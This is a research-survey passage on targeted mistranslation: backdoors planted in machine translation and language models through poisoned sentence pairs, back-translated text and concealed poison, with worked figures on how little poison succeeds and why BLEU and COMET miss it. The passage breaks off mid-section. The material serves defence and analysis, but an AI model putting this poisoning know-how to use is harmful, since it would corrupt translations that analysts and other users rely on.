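# Targeted mistranslation: poisoned training data and crafted inputs in machine translation, and what they mean for intelligence users

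## How translation systems learn, and where an outsider can interfere

Targeted mistranslation is a fault that someone deliberately causes in a machine translation system so that it mistranslates one chosen name or phrase but translates everything else normally. *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning* (Xu, Wang et al., 2021) gives a German-to-English example. After the researchers planted altered sentences in their system's training data, it translated a question about EU help for refugees as "What is the EU doing to stop refugees in Turkey?" The same system translated "refugees" correctly in a sentence about human rights and "help" correctly in a sentence about immigrants, and made the error only when the two words appeared together. Anyone who reads German would catch the mistake at once, but an intelligence analyst who reads foreign documents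 in English translation has only the fluent English sentence to judge by.

In the paper's terms, the trigger is the word, name or phrase in the source text that causes the wrong translation, here the German for "help refugees". The toxin is the wrong wording that the attacker wants to appear, here "stop". Xu and colleagues also describe toxins that add a word instead of replacing one, so that "President X" becomes "incompetent President X". Security researchers call the learned behaviour a backdoor because it appears only when the trigger is present.

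### Learning from sentence pairs

A neural translation system learns by adjusting a large set of numbers, its parameters, using examples from a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences paired with their translations. The tutorial *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) describes the statistical approach as using a model to give each possible target sentence a probability, then searching for the most probable one.

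Write X for a source sentence, Y for its translation in the corpus and θ for the parameters. Training looks for the θ that makes this sum, over all pairs in the corpus, as large as possible:

Σ log p(Y | X; θ)

The system writes the target sentence one piece (a word or part of a word) at a time, so each p is the product of the probabilities of the pieces, each given the source sentence and the pieces already written. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) fitted its model this way, and *Neural Machine Translation for the Indigenous Languages of the Americas* (2023) gives the same objective. When translating, the system either takes the most likely piece at each step or keeps several likely partial translations as it goes and picks the best.

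In the sum, a pair with a false translation counts as much as a pair with a good one. Suppose a corpus holds c clean instances, which translate the trigger correctly, and m poison instances, which pair it with the wrong translation. Suppose also, unrealistically, that the sentences are otherwise identical. If q is the probability that the system assigns to the wrong translation, the part of the sum that depends on q is m log q + c log(1 − q), which is largest when q = m / (m + c). With 4 clean and 12 poison instances, q is 0.75, and a system that always picks the most likely wording will mistranslate the trigger every time.

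Xu and colleagues call the presence of both clean and poison instances a collision. Actual results depart from this simple fraction because real sentences differ from one another and a network applies what it learns from one sentence to similar ones, but the fraction still shows why rarity matters. A corpus may have thousands of clean instances of "Germany" and none of a politician who rose to prominence last month. The poisoning budget, meaning the number of poison instances or their share of the training data, can therefore be tiny. For example, 12 planted pairs among 200,000 is 0.006 per cent.

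### Where the text comes from

Hardly anyone could pay translators to write tens of millions of sentence pairs, so developers collect existing ones. Some come from public corpora such as parliamentary proceedings and film subtitles. Far more can come from software that crawls multilingual websites and pairs sentences that look like translations of each other. Among the German–English collections that Xu and colleagues searched, the European Parliament corpus held 1.8 million pairs and ParaCrawl, a corpus of web text, held 58.8 million. They point out that the mining software filters for quality but does not check for malicious text.

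Developers also create training pairs through back-translation. They take ordinary text in the target language, such as English news, and use a second system to translate it into the source language, such as German. Each English sentence and its machine-made German version become an extra training pair. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Putting words into the system's mouth*, note that top competition systems relied on this method. It gives outsiders another way to interfere, because someone who publishes only in English can get a wording into the training pairs of a German-to-English system.

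Outsiders have another opening when two organisations share the training. One trains a large general system (pre-training), and another continues the training on a smaller dataset of its own (fine-tuning). The second organisation may inspect every sentence it adds but know nothing about the sentences the first one used. It lacks provenance, a record of where the data or the model came from and who has changed it since. Developers are probably most tempted to do without this record when they work on a low-resource language, one with little training text. Wang and colleagues expect these developers to use whatever text they can find, including text from dubious sources, though they tested only a simulation of that situation.

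General language models, the kind behind chatbots, now do much of the same work. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, runs the field's main competition. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) is subtitled "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet". *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in all 23 translation directions that used language models both to write candidate translations and to vote on the best. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent's Hunyuan Team, 2026) reports an average score of 88.0 out of 100 for Qwen3.8-Max, a general model, and 71.1 for Microsoft Translator, a dedicated commercial service. The exact gap deserves some caution because language models did the scoring and Tencent's own product is in the comparison, but the direction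 fits the rest of the evidence.

These models learn mostly from running text, by predicting what comes next. Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, attribute the models' surprising skill with historical languages to bilingual passages that were probably in the training text by chance. A planted translation could therefore sit in running text as well as in a parallel corpus. The training data is also harder for outsiders to inspect. Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Team ACK at SemEval-2025 Task 2*, had to use Wikipedia page views as a proxy for how often certain names occurred in the training data of the models they compared, because the developers had not published that data.

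### Planted data and crafted inputs

An outsider who wants to cause a particular mistranslation can manipulate either the system's training data or the document the victim gives it to translate.

To plant training data, an attacker needs control over some text that a developer will later collect, and may need nothing else. Xu and colleagues assume an attacker who can publish web pages but does not know how the target system works and cannot edit its corpus. The attacker has to act before training, perhaps long before the mistranslation matters, and has little control over which developers collect the text. If the attack works, the backdoor is stored in the system's parameters and affects every user who translates the trigger. Evidence of the attack remains in the poison instances, for as long as someone keeps the corpus, and in the system's behaviour, which anyone with access can test if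 they think of the right name.

An adversarial input is text that someone has altered so that a finished system, which nobody has tampered with, translates it wrongly. The attacker must control the document and acts when the system is used. The attack doesn't change the system, so it translates the next document normally. All the evidence is in the source text, so an office that files the English translation and discards the original loses that evidence.

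An attacker can search for an alteration that works with access to the target system's internals (white-box) or without it (black-box). Xu and colleagues wrote in 2021 that targeted attacks of this sort had largely been white-box, which made them awkward to use against a commercial service. White-box access can help with poisoning training data as well as with crafting inputs. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that used a model's internals to disguise poison instances in training data.

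### Names that occur anyway, and tokens that someone must insert

With planted data the attacker also has to choose a trigger, and published results on different sorts of trigger are easy to confuse.

A trigger can be a name that already occurs in the victim's documents. The attacker then doesn't need to alter those documents, because the system produces the wrong translation whenever a journalist or an official writes about the person. However, a name worth attacking will often have clean examples in the training corpus, which conflict with the poisoned ones. The attacker also can't control when the mistranslation appears, since any use of the name triggers it, and some users may recognize the error.

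Other triggers are odd strings or patterns that no ordinary writer would produce. *CL-Attack* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) divides earlier text triggers into fixed tokens and sentence patterns, and adds a new design, a paragraph that mixes several languages. An artificial trigger has practically no clean examples in the training data to counteract the poisoned ones, and it has no effect until the attacker uses it. But the attacker must get it into the document as well as the training data, and a careful reader could spot it in the source text. The paper reports success rates near 100 per cent with little poisoned data. That is weak evidence about how easily someone could corrupt the name of a real minister or town, because the training data is likely to contain clean examples of that name.

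### Why a good score can hide a bad name

Researchers usually report two numbers for a poisoned system. The attack success rate is the share of test sentences containing the trigger that the system mistranslates as the attacker intended. BLEU measures general quality by word overlap with a human reference translation. BLEU depends little on the attack success rate, as a made-up test of ten sentences shows.

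Let each reference translation have twenty words. Two of the ten sentences mention an invented town, Varen, and a poisoned system writes "Doren" both times. The attack success rate is two out of two, or 100 per cent; the other eight sentences do not enter into it. (Definitions differ slightly. Xu and colleagues count only the exact wrong translation as a success, while Wang and colleagues count any output that contains the toxin.)

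BLEU covers all ten sentences. It takes every run of one, two, three and four consecutive words in the output, finds what share of each also occurs in the reference, and combines the four shares by a geometric mean, with a deduction for output that is too short. Suppose the poisoned system otherwise matches the references word for word. One wrong word in the middle of a sentence spoils a single word, two runs of two, three runs of three and four runs of four. Over the whole test the shares are then 198 of 200, 186 of 190, 174 of 180 and 162 of 170, and BLEU comes to 97.2. Compare an untampered system that gets Varen right but uses a harmless synonym in the middle of three sentences:

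| Made-up system | BLEU | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Matches every reference word for word | 100 | 0% |
| The same, but writes "Doren" for "Varen" | 97.2 | 100% |
| Gets "Varen" right, uses three harmless synonyms | 95.8 | 0% |

A buyer who compared systems by BLEU score would choose the poisoned system over the last one. In a test of 2,000 such sentences with the same two mentions, the poisoned system would score 99.99. A test set will probably omit most names, and if it omits Varen, the fault cannot affect the score.

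Poisoning did not noticeably lower BLEU scores in tests on trained systems. Wang and colleagues report a BLEU of 33.5 for a poisoned system and 33.1 for a clean one. Xu and colleagues found that BLEU on a general test set stayed roughly level however many poison instances they added. BLEU rose on sentences that contained the trigger, probably because the planted sentences gave the system more training examples on that topic.

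Newer metrics, which learn from human ratings, are generally better but still have trouble with names. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found that COMET, one of the best known, is not sensitive enough to wrong names and numbers, and that extra training did not fully fix this. Lee and colleagues tested English-to-Korean translation of text full of names. The translation model NLLB-200 scored 0.89 on COMET but 0.17 on M-ETA, which checks only the names. They attribute the gap to names making up only a few of the words in a sentence.

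Studies from 2026 found similar problems. Quinjica and colleagues changed one thing at a time in English translations of Classical Chinese. BLEU did not penalise changing "crow" to "pigeon", and no metric they tried reliably caught a change from "duke" to "king". They standardised the scores within each metric, so the results show which errors a metric is least sensitive to better than they show how sensitive it is. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, swapped names in the reference instead of the output, so their evidence is less direct. Even the two most robust metrics gave a higher score with the falsified reference than with the original in about a quarter of cases.

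Human judges can catch a mistranslated name only if it appears in the test set. WMT (2026) planned to have people assess every submitted system except obviously bad outliers, instead of dropping weak systems based on automatic scores. That makes judges more likely to find a wrong name that does appear there.

### Telling an attack from an ordinary error

Translation systems get names wrong even when nobody interferes with them. *Hy-MT3* reports that Tencent's previous model translated a person's name, Xia Yuyu, as "summer rains". Tencent, again using language models as judges, found at least one mistranslation of some severity in 56.0 per cent of that model's outputs on 5,000 real-world samples, and in 31.8 per cent of the new model's. Lee and colleagues had bilingual annotators check 650 outputs from 13 models, mostly from 2024, and 266 had a wrong name. They deliberately chose difficult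 text, so the rate does not represent everyday use. Systems also drop words. Wang and colleagues saw an online service reduce "The great physicist Albert Einstein" to just the name.

A single mistranslated name is therefore poor evidence of an attack. Repetition does not add much, because a system that translates a name literally once may well do so every time. An error is more suspicious if it would benefit someone and the system translates comparable names correctly, but it could still be chance. Firm evidence has to come from outside the translation, such as poisoned examples in the training data or altered text in the source document.

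Lowering a system's overall quality is a different aim, and BLEU can detect it. Typing errors in the input can do this by accident, and an attacker could do it by filling a corpus with rubbish. As Xu and colleagues define the goal, a targeted attacker wants the system to keep translating the parts of the trigger and the toxin correctly when they occur separately, with little or no harm to its general output. The attack depends on the system working well enough that people keep trusting it.

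## Training experiments with planted sentence pairs

Xu and colleagues tested whether planted text can cause a chosen mistranslation by adding poisoned sentence pairs to a training set, training a system on it and counting the wrong translations. They did this first with a small system and then with one of the strongest of its day. When the corpus held no correct examples of the trigger, a few dozen poison instances were enough. When it held several thousand, the attack needed about two thousand poison instances to work half the time.

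### How the researchers set up the attack

The attacker in the paper's scenario can only publish web pages, but for these experiments the researchers put the poison instances straight into the training set. They tested separately whether mining software would collect such pairs from the web. The success rates therefore apply to an attacker whose text has already reached the corpus. A real attacker could fail earlier, for instance because the developer never uses the website or a filter drops the sentence.

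To make a poison instance, the researchers took a real sentence pair containing the trigger, left the German unchanged and changed the wording of the trigger in the English. The rest of the English is still an accurate translation, so a filter that looks for clumsy or badly matched sentences finds little to flag.

One attack changed "immigrants" to "illegal immigrants", and the other changed "help refugees" to "stop refugees". Each trigger covered every grammatical form the researchers found in a dictionary for the German words.

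The researchers trained the small system on IWSLT2016, which has about 196,900 German–English sentence pairs from transcripts of talks. Few of these sentences are about immigrants, so they searched much larger public corpora for real pairs containing the triggers. They found 15,296 for "immigrants" and used 15,000 of them in three rounds, each time making poison from 10,000 and testing on the other 5,000. For "help refugees" they found only 256, so they kept them all for testing and made the poison from 4,220 English sentences that a strong translation system had translated into German.

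Under the researchers' strict rule for success, "unlawful immigrants" would have counted as a failure, so the published rates may understate how often the poison did some damage. But the "immigrants" test sentences came from the same pool as the sentences the researchers turned into poison. That probably helped the attack, because a real victim's documents may look quite different from the planted sentences.

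### Triggers with no correct examples in the corpus

The researchers began with the easiest case for an attacker, which they compare to a system encountering a new word such as "COVID-19" or the name of a rising politician. They removed the 33 correct examples of "immigrants" from the talk transcripts, which had none of "help refugees", and then added between 2 and 8,192 poison instances.

With 16 poison instances, 0.008 per cent of the training data, the attack succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. This figure seems to be for "help refugees", for which success rose most sharply between 2 and 16 instances. For "immigrants", the sharp rise came between 16 and 32. The paper reports a success rate of at least 65 per cent with 32 instances, or 0.016 per cent of the data. Adding more instances raised the rate by smaller and smaller amounts, and with thousands of them the attack worked almost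 every time.

If only m / (m + c), the share of the trigger's examples that are poison, mattered, a single poison instance would be enough when there are no clean ones. In practice, a network must be trained on a phrase several times before it learns to produce it, so even without clean examples an attacker needs more than one or two sentences.

The researchers saw BLEU rise on sentences containing the trigger, and also on 5,000 sentence pairs that used "illegal" in its ordinary sense. They point out that a developer could take such a gain as a sign that the poisoned source is good and trust it more.

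### Collisions

Xu and colleagues tested how much correct examples of a common word weaken an attack by adding 16, 128 or 1,024 clean instances to the training data along with the poison. With 16 clean instances of "immigrants", they needed about twice as many poison instances as before to reach a success rate of around 80 per cent.

When poison instances far outnumbered clean ones, or the reverse, the system nearly always produced the majority translation. Between those extremes, the attack's success rate depended heavily on the number of poison instances. The researchers estimated that, where the success rate rose fastest, doubling the poison instances made it about five times as high. With 1,024 clean instances of "help refugees", this rise came between 512 and 1,024 poison instances, while the clean instances were still in the majority.

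They also found that the absolute numbers of clean and poison instances matter more than the ratio between them. When the corpus held equal numbers of both, the success rate was higher with 128 of each than with 16, and higher still with 1,024.

The paper doesn't explain this, but the strict way of counting success may be part of the reason. A system can't produce "illegal immigrants" unless it can produce "immigrants", and in a later experiment a system that had seen four or fewer correct examples in its final stage of training could not do that. If so, in some of the failures at low numbers the attack failed only because the system translated badly, and the user would still have received a wrong translation.

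The collision results also give developers a possible protection, which is to add correct examples of sensitive names before training.

### A system trained on 29.6 million pairs

The set of talk transcripts is tiny by commercial standards, so the researchers repeated the "immigrants" attack on the German-to-English system that had won the 2019 WMT competition. They trained it from scratch on 29.6 million sentence pairs, mostly from public web and parliamentary corpora. They left out back-translated text, an omission they judged unlikely to change the findings much.

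This corpus contained 9,868 correct examples of "immigrants" from the start. The researchers removed 3,512 that also appeared among their attack and test sentences, which left 6,356. The table gives their results and the poison's share of all the training data and of the examples containing the trigger.

| Poison instances | Share of training data | Share of the trigger's examples | Attack success rate | BLEU |
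|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | not reported | 40.7 |
| 512 | 0.0017% | 7.5% | 0.9% | 40.4 |
| 1,024 | 0.0035% | 13.9% | 15.6% | 40.7 |
| 2,048 | 0.0069% | 24.4% | 53.0% | 40.8 |
| 4,096 | 0.0138% | 39.2% | 87.3% | 40.8 |
| 8,192 | 0.0277% | 56.3% | 96.4% | 40.6 |

The paper reports some of these figures inconsistently. The text gives a success rate above 90 per cent with 4,096 instances, but the table gives 87.3 per cent, plus or minus 3.7. The introduction gives a budget of 0.1 per cent for this experiment, which would be about 29,600 instances, more than three times the largest number in the table. The table is the better source because it gives each result separately with its margin of error.

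In a real network, the attack's success rate can be much higher than the poison's share of the trigger's training examples. When 2,048 poison instances were used with 6,356 clean ones, three out of four examples of the trigger were still correct. The system nevertheless produced the malicious wording in more than half of the test sentences, whereas a system that followed the majority would have translated the word correctly every time. With 4,096 poison instances, still a minority, the attack succeeded in about seven out of eight cases.

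One likely reason is that the poison sentences resembled the test sentences, and a network relies most on training examples similar to its input. Removing the 3,512 overlapping pairs also made the attack easier. With all 9,868 correct examples included, 2,048 poison instances would have made up 17 per cent of the total instead of 24. The researchers had good reason to remove the pairs, since this kept the test comparable with their earlier ones, but a real attacker would have faced all 9,868 correct examples.

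The experiment doesn't establish whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the data, so that a corpus ten times the size would need ten times the poison. In the small system, 16 poisoned instances, or 0.008 per cent of the data, gave about 60 per cent success, and in the large one 2,048 instances, or 0.007 per cent, gave 53 per cent. The shares and success rates are similar, but the poison in the large system had to compete with 6,356 correct examples, while the small system had none. Xu and colleagues did not train the large system without those examples, so their results can't separate the effect of corpus size from the effect of competition.

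Work on language models suggests that size matters less. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and made them produce gibberish after an artificial trigger. The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size, although these made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. It failed with 100 documents.

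Training data contains no correct examples of an artificial trigger to offset the planted ones, so this result applies much more to a brand-new name than to a common word. If it carries over to translation, a few dozen planted pairs might be enough to control how a system translates such a name, even in a corpus of tens of millions of pairs. The 2,048 instances in the table would then be the number needed to attack a common word.

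A budget given as a percentage can also mislead because adding clean data lowers the percentage without necessarily weakening the backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned language models on a fixed set of poisoned examples and found that the backdoor sometimes grew stronger when they added clean data. In one test, a model trained on 600 poisoned examples alone showed the intended odd behaviour in at most 10 per cent of its answers. When the researchers added 20,000 clean examples, the rate rose above 70 per cent.

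Their clean examples did not contain the trigger, so they are not clean instances in the sense of a collision. These examples seem to have helped the model associate the behaviour with the trigger rather than with the task in general. A translation corpus always contains plenty of sentences without the trigger, so it would already provide this contrast. But a developer who trained a test system on a suspicious batch of data alone, to check it for harm, could wrongly conclude that the batch was safe.

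### Names of people and organisations

The cases that matter most to an intelligence office often involve names rather than common nouns such as "immigrants". Xu and colleagues attacked ten names, five of people and five of organisations, with 32 poison instances and 1,000 test sentences for each. They put "fraud" before each person's name and a malicious web address after each organisation's name. They report that the attacks were generally effective for all ten.

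That is evidence that the method works for more than one phrase, but the names were easy to handle. The people included Shakespeare and Albert Einstein, whose names look the same in German and English, so the system only had to copy the name and add something. None of these trials made the system replace one person's name with another's or one town with another, the kind of error an analyst would find hardest to notice.

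The researchers also tried ten adjectives as toxins in front of "immigrants", five flattering and five not. Both kinds worked about equally well. Adjectives that were rare in the training data tended to work better, with a correlation of −0.47 between frequency and success. They suggest, plausibly, that a system learns a rare word mostly from the poison and so associates it with the trigger. But with only ten words, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in six.

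*Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (Chen, Cheng and Huang, 2023) provides a better test of a rare name, in translation from English into German and Czech. The researchers took ordinary sentences containing "him" or "her", replaced the pronoun with a surname absent from their clean training data, and put an insult in the corresponding place in the translation. They wanted the system to learn to write the insult instead of the name.

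In the smallest test, planted pairs made up 0.02 per cent of the training data, or about 900 pairs out of 4.5 million for German and 200 out of 1.0 million for Czech. The researchers then translated 1,000 real tweets that contained the surname. The insult appeared in 88.3 per cent of the German translations and 89.5 per cent of the Czech ones, and BLEU on general text fell by less than 0.1.

This is stronger evidence about names than the ten cases above, because the toxin replaced the name and the test sentences came from people who knew nothing of the experiment. However, the researchers counted any output containing the insult as a success, which is looser than requiring an exact match of the whole phrase. The experiment also doesn't show how few pairs are enough, because the researchers tested nothing below 0.02 per cent.

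Results were much less reliable when Chen and colleagues tried to make the name trigger a whole planted sentence. Success on the tweets ranged from 0 to 53 per cent, depending on how they built the poison, and also varied greatly with the name's position in the sentence. A one-word change seems to fit the way translation systems already link particular words in the source to particular words in the output.

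### Three kinds of network

The results so far come from the Transformer, the type of network behind most modern translation systems. Xu and colleagues ran the same attack, without clean instances, on two older types. The Transformer was the most vulnerable at every budget, followed by a convolutional network and then a recurrent network.

The order matches the systems' general translation quality. The Transformer had a BLEU score of 29.6, the convolutional network 26.9 and the recurrent network 25.2. The researchers suggest that a system that learns translations better also learns bad translations better. Size can't explain the order, since the Transformer was the smallest of the three, with 61 million parameters against 187 million for the convolutional network.

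Three networks are too few to establish a trend, but Chen and colleagues also found the Transformer easier to poison than a convolutional network. At the smallest budget, 54.7 per cent of the German tweets came out of the convolutional network with the insult, compared with 88.3 per cent for the Transformer. Neither paper shows any sign that better systems are more resistant to poisoning.

### Poison in pre-training and in fine-tuning

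When one organisation pre-trains a system and another fine-tunes it, it matters which of the two stages the attacker reaches.

Xu and colleagues first poisoned the pre-training data. They trained a system on the talk transcripts with between 2 and 8,192 poison instances of "immigrants", then fine-tuned it on about 361,400 pairs of news commentary to which they added between 2 and 1,024 clean instances. After fine-tuning, the attack's highest success rate was 3 per cent, with eight clean instances in the fine-tuning data. In the other cases it was close to zero.

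Oddly, the attack did worse with fewer than eight clean instances. By then the system could no longer produce the word "immigrants", so it couldn't produce "illegal immigrants" either. This suggests that the fine-tuning erased all the vocabulary from the first stage, both clean and poisoned.

The 3 per cent figure deserves more caution than it usually gets. It is an average over all 13 poisoning budgets, including tiny ones at which the attack would probably have failed anyway. That average is consistent with a success rate of up to 39 per cent at one budget and none at the others. The fine-tuning set was also nearly twice as large as the pre-training set. Normally the pre-training corpus is huge and the fine-tuning set is a small collection of the user's own texts, which would presumably overwrite less of what the model learned in pre-training.

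Poison was much more effective in the fine-tuning data. The researchers put 128, 1,024 or 8,192 clean instances into the pre-training data and the poison into the fine-tuning data. The attack succeeded more often than when they trained a new system from scratch on the same news commentary with the same clean and poison instances mixed together. Clean instances in pre-training gave little protection against poison in fine-tuning.

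They then fine-tuned the released version of the 2019 competition winner on the talk transcripts. With 32 poison instances, or 0.016 per cent of the fine-tuning data, the attack succeeded nearly 80 per cent of the time. When they trained the same design from scratch, 512 instances had achieved only 0.9 per cent. If the released system was trained on roughly the same public corpora as the one they trained themselves, its training data had already included thousands of correct translations of the word. The talk transcripts contained no more than 33, so the poison had little or no competition in the final stage.

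Fine-tuning adjusts a system's parameters using only the fine-tuning data, and nothing pulls the system back towards what it learned before. An office that adapts a system to its own work should therefore worry most about the small dataset it adds, which is also the one it can inspect.

Chen and colleagues later found, however, that fine-tuning was harder to poison than training from scratch. At their smallest poisoning budget, the surname attack on translation into German worked on 17.3 per cent of the tweets after poisoned fine-tuning, compared with 88.3 per cent after poisoned training from scratch. At ten times that budget, the gap narrowed to 84.7 against 93.8 per cent.

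They say the result was weak because neither the surname nor the insult had occurred in pre-training, so the system had to learn both words in a small number of steps. In the "immigrants" attack, the system already knew every word and only had to combine them. If that is right, a new name is easy to attack when a system is trained from scratch but takes more poisoned examples in a short fine-tuning run. This is still a guess, because the two papers also differ in languages, toxins and length of training.

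Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pre-training text of language models with up to 7 billion parameters, then trained the models further as chatbots on clean data. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after this training.

The difference from the 3 per cent result probably lies in the clean data. The chatbot training was small compared with the pre-training and contained nothing to correct what the models produced after the trigger, whereas the translation system was trained on a large second dataset that included correct translations of the targeted word. A buyer who fine-tunes a translation system on a few thousand clean documents that never mention a certain name is closer to the chatbot case, so it would be unwise to count on the fine-tuning to remove a backdoor for that name.

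### Poison that does not contain the trigger

All the poisoned examples described so far contain the trigger. If an office notices that its system mistranslates a name, it can search the training data for that name and find them. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) asked whether an attacker could use poisoned examples that don't contain the trigger.

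They trained a Transformer from scratch on 160,239 German–English pairs, again from transcripts of talks. One attack was meant to turn "iced coffee" (a single word in German, "Eiskaffee") into "hot coffee", and another to turn "beef burger" into "fish burger". They wrote 36 test sentences and checked by hand whether the exact wrong phrase appeared in the translation.

The baseline was ordinary poison, in which the German sentence contains "Eiskaffee" and the English one says "hot coffee". With more than 30 such pairs, about 0.02 per cent of the data, the attack succeeded every time. Xu and colleagues report a success rate of at least 65 per cent for 32 instances in a corpus of similar size. The two results are reasonably consistent, given that a handful of sentences written for a test will be less varied than thousands taken from real texts.

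For the concealed version they treated the choice of poison as an optimisation problem. Write P for the set of poison examples and θ(P) for the parameters that result from training on the clean data and P together. The attacker wants the P that makes this quantity as small as possible:

L(θ(P))

L measures how unlikely the system is to produce the words "hot coffee" when it translates sentences about iced coffee. Solving the problem exactly would require training a new system for every candidate P, which would take too much computation. The researchers instead estimated how a single training step on a candidate would change L, and used that estimate to choose which words to swap, one at a time. They started with ordinary poison and kept swapping until none of the forbidden words remained.

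Concealment made the attack much weaker. It began to work only with more than 50 examples. With 150, or 0.09 per cent of the data, the success rate was a little over 40 per cent. That is about 15 successes on 36 test sentences, so the true rate could plausibly be between 27 and 58 per cent. The researchers repeated examples several times to reach 150. A developer who deletes duplicate sentences, as builders of web corpora commonly do, would cut the number to about 50, where the attack had barely begun to work.

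The concealment was also only partial. For translation, the researchers relaxed their rule and allowed "coffee" and "burger" to stay in the poison, but excluded "iced", "hot", "beef" and "fish". A search for "Eiskaffee" would find nothing, but a search for sentences about coffee would turn up some strange ones, because the method leaves made-up words and broken phrases.

Concealment worked better in a simpler task. When the same researchers attacked a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, 50 concealed examples made it misclassify 49 per cent of the negative reviews that mentioned a certain film. They think translation is harder to attack because each source phrase is closely tied to its translation.

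The two groups disagree about how much access this attack requires. Xu and colleagues call it white-box and say it needs the model's parameters. Wallace and colleagues say they assume no access to the victim's parameters, and their experiments partly support this claim. They designed the poison on several models of their own and tested it on new ones with different random starting values.

But they designed the poison using models with the same architecture as the victims, and according to the paper, an attack on a production system would require some knowledge of its architecture and training data. That is less than full access, but considerably more than an outsider with a website usually has. The iced coffee result therefore does not show that an attacker could conceal poison from a commercial service whose design and data are secret.

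### Repetition by other groups

A few searches of preprints found no exact repetition of either experiment, which is only weak evidence that none exists. The surname test by Chen and colleagues comes closest to independently checking the central claim that a very small share of planted pairs can change how a system translates one name. It supports the claim with other languages and much larger corpora than the talk transcripts.

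Some related tests bear less directly on the question. *BadNL* (2020) reports success rates above 90 per cent for three types of trigger in an English-to-German system, with a loss of less than 0.2 BLEU. The researchers fine-tuned the system on 4.56 million pairs, of which 0.1 to 1.0 per cent were poisoned, so even the smallest dose was more than 4,500 pairs. More importantly, an attacker has to insert these types of trigger into the document being translated.

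*Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) reports that a single pass of fine-tuning was enough to plant a backdoor in an English-to-French system, but this backdoor, too, responds to altered text.

The experiments cover a narrow range of languages. German, Czech and French all have large, well-studied corpora and use the Latin alphabet, so a system can copy most names letter by letter. Xu and colleagues mention that early French–English trials led to similar conclusions, but they report results only for German. Translation from Arabic, Russian or Chinese requires converting names from one script to another, often with several accepted spellings. That might make an attack harder to notice, since readers are used to seeing a name spelled in different ways. It might also make the poison less effective, because the correct examples and the poison would each be split among several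 spellings. These experiments provide no evidence for either effect.

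## Training experiments with planted text in one language

In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, the attacker had to supply both a German sentence and its false English translation. If the developer uses back-translation, an attacker needs to plant only English sentences, because the developer's own English-to-German system produces the German translations.

Wang and colleagues found that English text planted in this way can make a German-to-English system add a chosen word to a name. Most planted sentences do little damage, however, because the reverse system usually translates the added word along with the rest of the sentence.

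### How a planted sentence becomes a poison instance

Suppose an attacker wants the system to write "reprobate Albert Einstein" wherever a German text has only "Albert Einstein". The attacker publishes an English sentence about the physicist with "reprobate" in front of his name. If the reverse system translates the whole sentence, the German translation also contains a word for "reprobate". The two sentences then match accurately, and training on them teaches the system only to translate the German insult as the English one.

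If the reverse system leaves out "reprobate", the German half of the pair only mentions Einstein, while the English half calls him a reprobate. The pair is then a poison instance, much like one an attacker would write by hand.

A planted sentence can have some effect even when the reverse system translates the toxin. A translation system learns which English words often appear together as well as which English words match the German. Training on many sentences with "reprobate" beside "Einstein" makes the combination more likely in the output, whatever the German contains. Wang and colleagues expected this effect to be weak, since it doesn't directly link the toxin to the German name.

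They illustrated the omissions by using two commercial services to translate one English sentence about "the Nobel Prize reprobate Albert Einstein" into German, French and Chinese. Five of the six translations omitted "reprobate", and the sixth, in French, attached it to the Nobel Prize. They chose this sentence as an illustration, so five out of six is not a typical rate. In their experiments with simple insertion, between 1.7 and 19.4 per cent of the planted sentences passed their test for a dropped toxin.

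### Why translation systems leave words out

Researchers call this kind of omission under-translation. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Addressing the Under-Translation Problem from the Perspective of Decoding Objective*, trace it to the way a system chooses among possible translations. A common method, beam search, keeps several partial translations and finally picks the Y that maximises

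log P(Y | X) / |Y|^α

where X is the source sentence, |Y| is the length of the translation and α sets how strongly length counts. With α = 1, this is the average log-probability per piece. A word with many acceptable translations lowers the average, because the probability is spread over all of them.

In a made-up example, a full translation has eleven pieces, ten with a probability of 0.8 and an adjective with a probability of 0.1. Its average log-probability is −0.41. If dropping the adjective lowers the next word's probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the average is −0.36, so the system ranks the incomplete sentence higher. An adjective is easy to lose because the sentence still reads well without it.

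Shao and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial language of three words, one of which had much less predictable translations than the others. They found 53 omissions and 12 repetitions in 1,000 test sentences, and the unpredictable word was overrepresented in the sentences with omissions. Wang and colleagues found a matching pattern in their attack when they tried twelve toxins with Einstein's name. Success rates were higher for toxins that the reverse system dropped more often and for toxins with less predictable translations. Wang and colleagues still regarded the exact causes of under-translation as an open question.

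Newer models omit less text, though the amount varies by model. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026) reports under-translation below 7 per cent and outright omission below 5.4 per cent for eight language models on a literary test. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, and found that omission or truncation was the most common major error among the outputs selected for checking. Grok 4.3 accounted for 48 such cases, while GPT-5.5 had only nine major errors of any kind. Neither study inserted an odd adjective beside a name, so neither measures how often models would omit one planted by an attacker.

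### Results with a small training set

Wang and colleagues trained the small system on about 200,000 sentence pairs from transcripts of talks and a similar number of back-translated English news sentences. To this data they added 1,024 planted sentences, about 0.25 per cent of the total. They then tested the system on German sentences from Wikipedia that contained the trigger.

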